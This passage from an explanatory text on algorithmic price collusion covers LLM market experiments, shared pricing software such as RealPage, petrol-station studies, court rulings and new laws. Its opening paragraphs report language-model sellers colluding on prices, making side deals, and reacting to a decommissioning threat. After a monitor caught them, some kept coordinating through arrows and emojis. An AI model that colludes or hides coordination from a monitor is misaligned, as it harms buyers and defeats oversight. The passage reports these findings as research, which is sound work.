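With messages, the sellers' reasoning showed more coordination and they asked for higher prices, but they earned less. The uncertainty ranges for the two profit figures overlap, so the fall could be due to chance. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that the sellers made roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. On the same rough estimate, buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to $410, mostly because fewer trades took place.

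In the market that Agrawal and colleagues study, five buyers and five sellers each trade one lot per round, and supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. They treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price, but a price slightly above $90 is weak evidence of collusion because it is still within that range. The number of trades is a better sign of harm.

Instructions to the sellers affected the price more than the sellers' messages did. When the chief executive sent a note threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average price rose to $96.26. Monitoring the sellers' messages lowered the average price to $86.24 without that threat, but had almost no effect with it. After the monitor caught sellers colluding, they could send only five characters at a time, and some tried to keep coordinating with arrows and emojis.

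*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* gave three buyers and three sellers an optional chat channel and tested 13 models from 2025. Another language model rated how illegal the sellers' conduct was on a scale up to 10. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns winning, but the experiment doesn't compare prices with and without the channel.

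When traders on the same side of the market could no longer message one another, some sellers made private deals with buyers instead. In one game, Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, which put both ahead of their rivals and produced a trade at 52. The rating model classified such deals as collusion. They harm the traders they shut out, but they can also break a sellers' cartel. For example, a DeepSeek model arranged to sell to one buyer below its rivals' price floor.

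### One agency, several bidders

In advertising, a ring can form without any communication between bidders. Many advertisers hire an agency to bid for them, and one agency may represent several companies that want the same search term. If an agency represents the bidders with values of 10 and 8 in the second-price example, it can lower the second-highest bid, and the advertisers needn't even know that they share an agency.

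In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021) studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. They estimate that the average rise in concentration caused by mergers and acquisitions among intermediaries that bid for advertisers reduced Google's revenue by about 11%. Google, the direct loser, has considerable market power of its own, and shoppers may benefit if advertisers pass on some of the savings.

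In *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) compare the VCG auction with the generalised second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays the bid ranked just below its own. They find that when an agency coordinates its clients' bids, VCG produces more revenue and more total value, despite its reputation for being vulnerable to collusion. Under either format, the platform cannot tell from a low bid whether the advertiser had little interest in the keyword or its agency was also bidding for a rival.

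## Shared pricing software in real markets

The theorems take k, the size of the largest coalition, as given. In a traditional cartel, k stays small because organising is difficult. Ten sellers negotiating directly with one another need 45 pairwise agreements, and a hundred need 4,950. If they all hire the same software vendor, each seller needs only one contract and no contact with the others, so the vendor can make k as large as its number of clients.

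The theorems give stronger guarantees when k is larger, but a vendor that sets prices for all its clients has already made them act as one player. As in the ten-seller Cournot market, this raises the price even if the other sellers adjust, so buyers need rules that keep k small.

### When a client list acts as a coalition

Clients who share a vendor form a coalition only if they follow its advice and the vendor has a reason to maximise their joint profit. Harrington examined the vendor's motives in a 2022 model of outsourced pricing. In the model, the vendor sells a rule that adapts prices to demand, and each firm decides for itself whether to buy it. The vendor earns most by maximising the difference between a firm's profit with the rule and without it. Average prices then stay at the competitive level, but they respond more strongly to demand, which leaves the firms' customers somewhat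 worse off.

In a small example market, two sellers have no costs, and each sells a − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The level of demand, a, is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. Only the software can detect which, so a seller without it has to charge the same price in both cases.

| What the software maximises | Price at low and high demand | Profit per seller if both use it | Profit of a seller that refuses it | Most a seller would pay | Buyers' surplus |
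|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client's own profit | 0.533; 0.800 | 0.462 | 0.444 | 0.018 | 0.924 |
| What each seller would pay | 0.467; 0.867 | 0.464 | 0.444 | 0.020 | 0.909 |
| The sellers' joint profit | 0.800; 1.200 | 0.520 | 0.563 | −0.043 | 0.520 |

The third rule earns sellers the most, but none would buy it, because a seller that refused it could undercut a rival committed to high prices. Cournot cartels break up for the same reason.

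A vendor can get around this by making the rule depend on who has signed up, as Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator does. Suppose the software charges the joint-profit prices if both sellers subscribe, and the prices in the second row if only one does. Each seller would then pay up to 0.076, nearly four times as much as for the best rule that ignores the client list. Vendors know who their clients are, so Harrington's result is reassuring only where the software can't use that information.

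Clients can also ignore the advice, but landlords who use software from RealPage, the largest US vendor of rent-setting programs, reportedly accept 80 to 90% of its recommendations (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*). The advice clearly affects rents, but landlords would presumably accept good competitive advice just as often. Researchers therefore have to look at prices to tell whether the advice is competitive or collusive.

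### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol stations often change their prices several times a day, so they are natural customers for outside developers of pricing software. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from a2i Systems. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to competition after such software became widely available in 2017.

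Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) had to infer which stations had adopted the pricing software. They looked for abrupt changes in each station's pricing, such as how often its price changed, and found that most occurred around the time the software became available. But a station may adopt software because its local market is already changing. They therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since headquarters are less likely to be responding to competition around a single station.

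Assad and the same co-authors gave these estimates in a 2020 working paper:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Adopting station with no local rival | None |
| Adopting station with local rivals | +9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | None |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

The published study found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software. A margin is only the part of the price above cost, so pump prices rose by much less than 28%.

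Margins did not change at stations without rivals. Those stations should have gained too if the software had merely forecast demand better, so weaker competition is the likelier explanation. Margins rose only where every seller in the local market had adopted the software.

The study can't show whether those sellers acted as one player, because it doesn't identify each station's vendor. Two stations may have shared an adviser, or two separate programs may have learned to respond to each other's price cuts. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes the first possibility as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub and its users as the spokes. The study also infers adoption from prices, and two managers who started tracking each other closely by hand could have produced a similar pattern. A brand's headquarters might have changed other policies at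 the same time, but those changes could explain the results only if they didn't affect isolated stations' margins.

### Rented flats in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim know which software each landlord used, so they can test whether clients of the same vendor act together. They collected adoption dates by hand from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media, and combined them with yearly rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, landlords used pricing software for about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the flats in the data, and all 20 of the largest management companies used it.

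The software could affect rents by helping each landlord react faster to the market, or by setting the rents that maximise its users' joint profit. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| | Downturn | Recovery | More neighbours using the same software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster reactions | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
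| Joint profit | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |
| Observed among users | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

The downturn of 2008–2010 shows that the software helped landlords react faster, and renters benefited at the time. The last column also suggests coordination, but rising costs in neighbourhoods where many landlords used the software could produce the same pattern.

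To separate the effects of costs and coordination on rents, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand in ten cities. They then calculated the markups landlords would charge under each of two assumptions, that each landlord maximised its own profit or that all users of the same program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting the markup from the rent gives the cost implied by each assumption. If an assumption is correct, unexplained changes in its implied cost should be unrelated to certain other features of the market. The results were more consistent with joint profit maximisation among the users of each of the two main programs, RealPage's YieldStar and its rival LRO. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups.

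In these data, coordination appears to extend only to clients of the same software. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 and then served more than 95% of adopters, but it kept the two systems separate, and the researchers found no significant effect of the purchase on rents or occupancy. Common ownership apparently did not lead the two groups of clients to coordinate with each other, at least in the first two years.

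The test only compares two models, so the one it favours may still be wrong. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooling information can change the rents landlords charge even if each maximises its own profit. The test could therefore favour the joint-profit model over a model of competition without shared information. The records of who managed each building also date from 2019, so some buildings are counted as adopters too early. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that this makes the test less likely to find coordination.

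Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added an average of $25 a month to the markup on each flat priced with the software in 2019. They put the total at $1.5 billion a year, though RealPage's figures imply about 4.2 million flats nationwide, which would make it roughly $1.3 billion. White House economists estimated $70 a month and $3.8 billion for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Their total implies about 4.5 million flats, so the two estimates differ mainly in the markup. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) isolates the effect of price coordination and leaves out any benefit from faster reactions.

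A PYMNTS article, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, gives a reason why the lower figure might be right. A nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so such buildings compete only weakly, and coordinating their rents has little further effect.

### How courts infer an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Firms that independently choose the same price don't break it. When firms share a vendor, each has a contract with that vendor (the "hub"), but plaintiffs must also show an agreement among the firms themselves (the "rim"). To show this, they can use parallel conduct together with "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement more likely.

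On 29 July 2026, in Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit let hotel guests pursue an algorithmic price-fixing claim against casino-hotels in Atlantic City and their software vendor, Cendyn. It was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The guests allege that the hotels continuously sent Cendyn their private room rates and occupancy and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time, according to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026). They also allege that rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell.

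A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit found enough evidence of one in the hotels' simultaneous use of the software, their exchange of private data, and each hotel's knowledge that its competitors were also clients. The hotels argued that they could always override the software. The court replied that "[p]rices are fixed when they are agreed upon", whether or not everyone sticks to them.

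Another plus factor resembles the test for a Nash equilibrium. An empty room loses a casino hotel gambling revenue as well as the room rate, so at least some hotels should have gained by cutting their rates. If none cut them, either an agreement or fear of retaliation may have stopped them. The exchange of private data is therefore important to the case, because hotels that only feared retaliation could have watched one another's public rates instead.

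The Ninth Circuit appeals court had reached the opposite result in August 2025 in Gibson v. Cendyn, a case about Las Vegas hotels and the same software. But those plaintiffs had abandoned their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal, and they didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another. The Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026).

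The Third Circuit wrote that the Sherman Act protects "independent centers of decision-making", each of which game theory would count as one player. Its decision could lower k by making it risky to join a vendor that pools rivals' data. It also lets plaintiffs seek evidence of how the software works, but the court has not found that anyone broke the law. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses that sharing a pricing tool isn't automatically unlawful. If sellers bought programs from different vendors, and those programs reacted only to public prices, plaintiffs would have no hub or data exchange to point to.

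### What the RealPage settlement changes

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. They alleged that landlords had agreed to share private data through RealPage's software and use it to align their rents. RealPage settled with the department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and a later department document treats the judgment as final.

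The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) distinguishes between training the software's models and running them to recommend a rent. When it runs, the software may generally use only the landlord's own private data and public information. RealPage may train the models on other landlords' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. If a building has too little history of its own, RealPage may borrow another owner's data, but only from a different urban area, and it may not give competing buildings in one area the same borrowed data.

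Other terms make it easier for landlords to depart from the recommended rent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from rewarding landlords for accepting recommendations or from making recommendations harder to reject. If a landlord limits how far the recommended rent can move in a day, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. To restrict other ways of sharing information, the judgment also bans discussion of pricing strategies at user meetings and the collection of private data through surveys. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months.

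These terms probably lower k, but they don't specify whose profit the software should maximise. Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell from public documents whether RealPage's calculations used the demand facing one landlord or all RealPage clients combined. The difference matters because tenants leave one expensive building more readily than they leave a neighbourhood where every building is expensive.

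Even a program that uses only its own client's data can confuse the effect of its client raising its price alone with the effect of both sellers raising their prices. In the small market above, a seller that raises its price by 0.1 alone loses 0.1 units of sales, but if its rival does the same, it loses only 0.05. If the two prices have always moved together, a program that omits the rival's price will estimate the smaller loss from its client's records and recommend a price equal to a, which is the joint-profit price. The ban on giving competing buildings the same borrowed data addresses one source of this error, but similar records could still produce it.

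The settlement binds only RealPage, and the broader dispute continues. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 a court refused to dismiss the remaining case. Two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, have settled with Illinois.

Renters also sued, and a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025, and the defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The payment raises the expected cost of a joint deviation, but only slightly compared with the possible gain. If the software added $25 a month to the rent on 4.2 million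 flats, the fund equals about three and a half months of the extra rent, while the settlements cover more than seven years.

### State laws on shared algorithms

McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law doesn't adequately address arrangements like RealPage's, and that new laws should target their critical features without burdening the rest. California and New York have passed laws on shared pricing software.

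California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law therefore raises the expected cost of colluding and helps expose private data exchanges, but it doesn't limit how many clients a vendor may have.

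New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to housing. Landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents using recommendations from software that collects and analyses data from several owners. This targets k more directly, because plaintiffs need not prove a separate agreement among the landlords. A vendor could presumably still serve many landlords if it kept each one's data separate.

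Neither state's law on shared software bans high prices set by programs that firms developed separately. Two shops that get prices from the same language model, and give it each other's public prices, might be using a shared method as California defines it. But they would not break the state's bans without an agreement or coercion.

### Coordination without an agreement in European law

EU law can treat sellers who coordinate without any agreement as collectively dominant. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids firms from abusing a dominant position, whether they hold it alone or together. The European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on 3 September that allow it to find collective dominance based on tacit coordination alone. According to the guidelines, algorithms from platforms or other third parties may make such coordination easier, even between firms that differ in size or costs,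 and may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

The guidelines list four factors, which closely match the conditions for collusion in a repeated market:

- The firms can arrive at a common understanding of what to coordinate on.
- They can see when one of them departs from it.
- They have a credible way to deter departures.
- Competitors and customers can't undo the result.

The third condition doesn't require proof that anyone made or carried out a threat. The prospect of returning to normal competition may be enough, as in a grim trigger. Programs that never exchange a message can therefore meet all four conditions if they have learned to answer price cuts with price cuts. Programs that charge high prices only because they have never tested lower ones would probably fail the third, since nothing deters them from cutting prices.

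But dominance isn't illegal in itself, and these guidelines deal only with conduct that shuts out competitors. Suppose ten shops' programs keep prices high and the shops then force a new discounter off their common platform. The guidelines could apply to the exclusion, but not to the high prices that came before it. The guidelines make it harder to protect a coalition from outsiders, but they don't lower k or require firms to reveal side channels. Among the proposals described earlier, regret audits and behavioural tests address the prices more directly, because they examine how a program sets prices whether or not it communicates.
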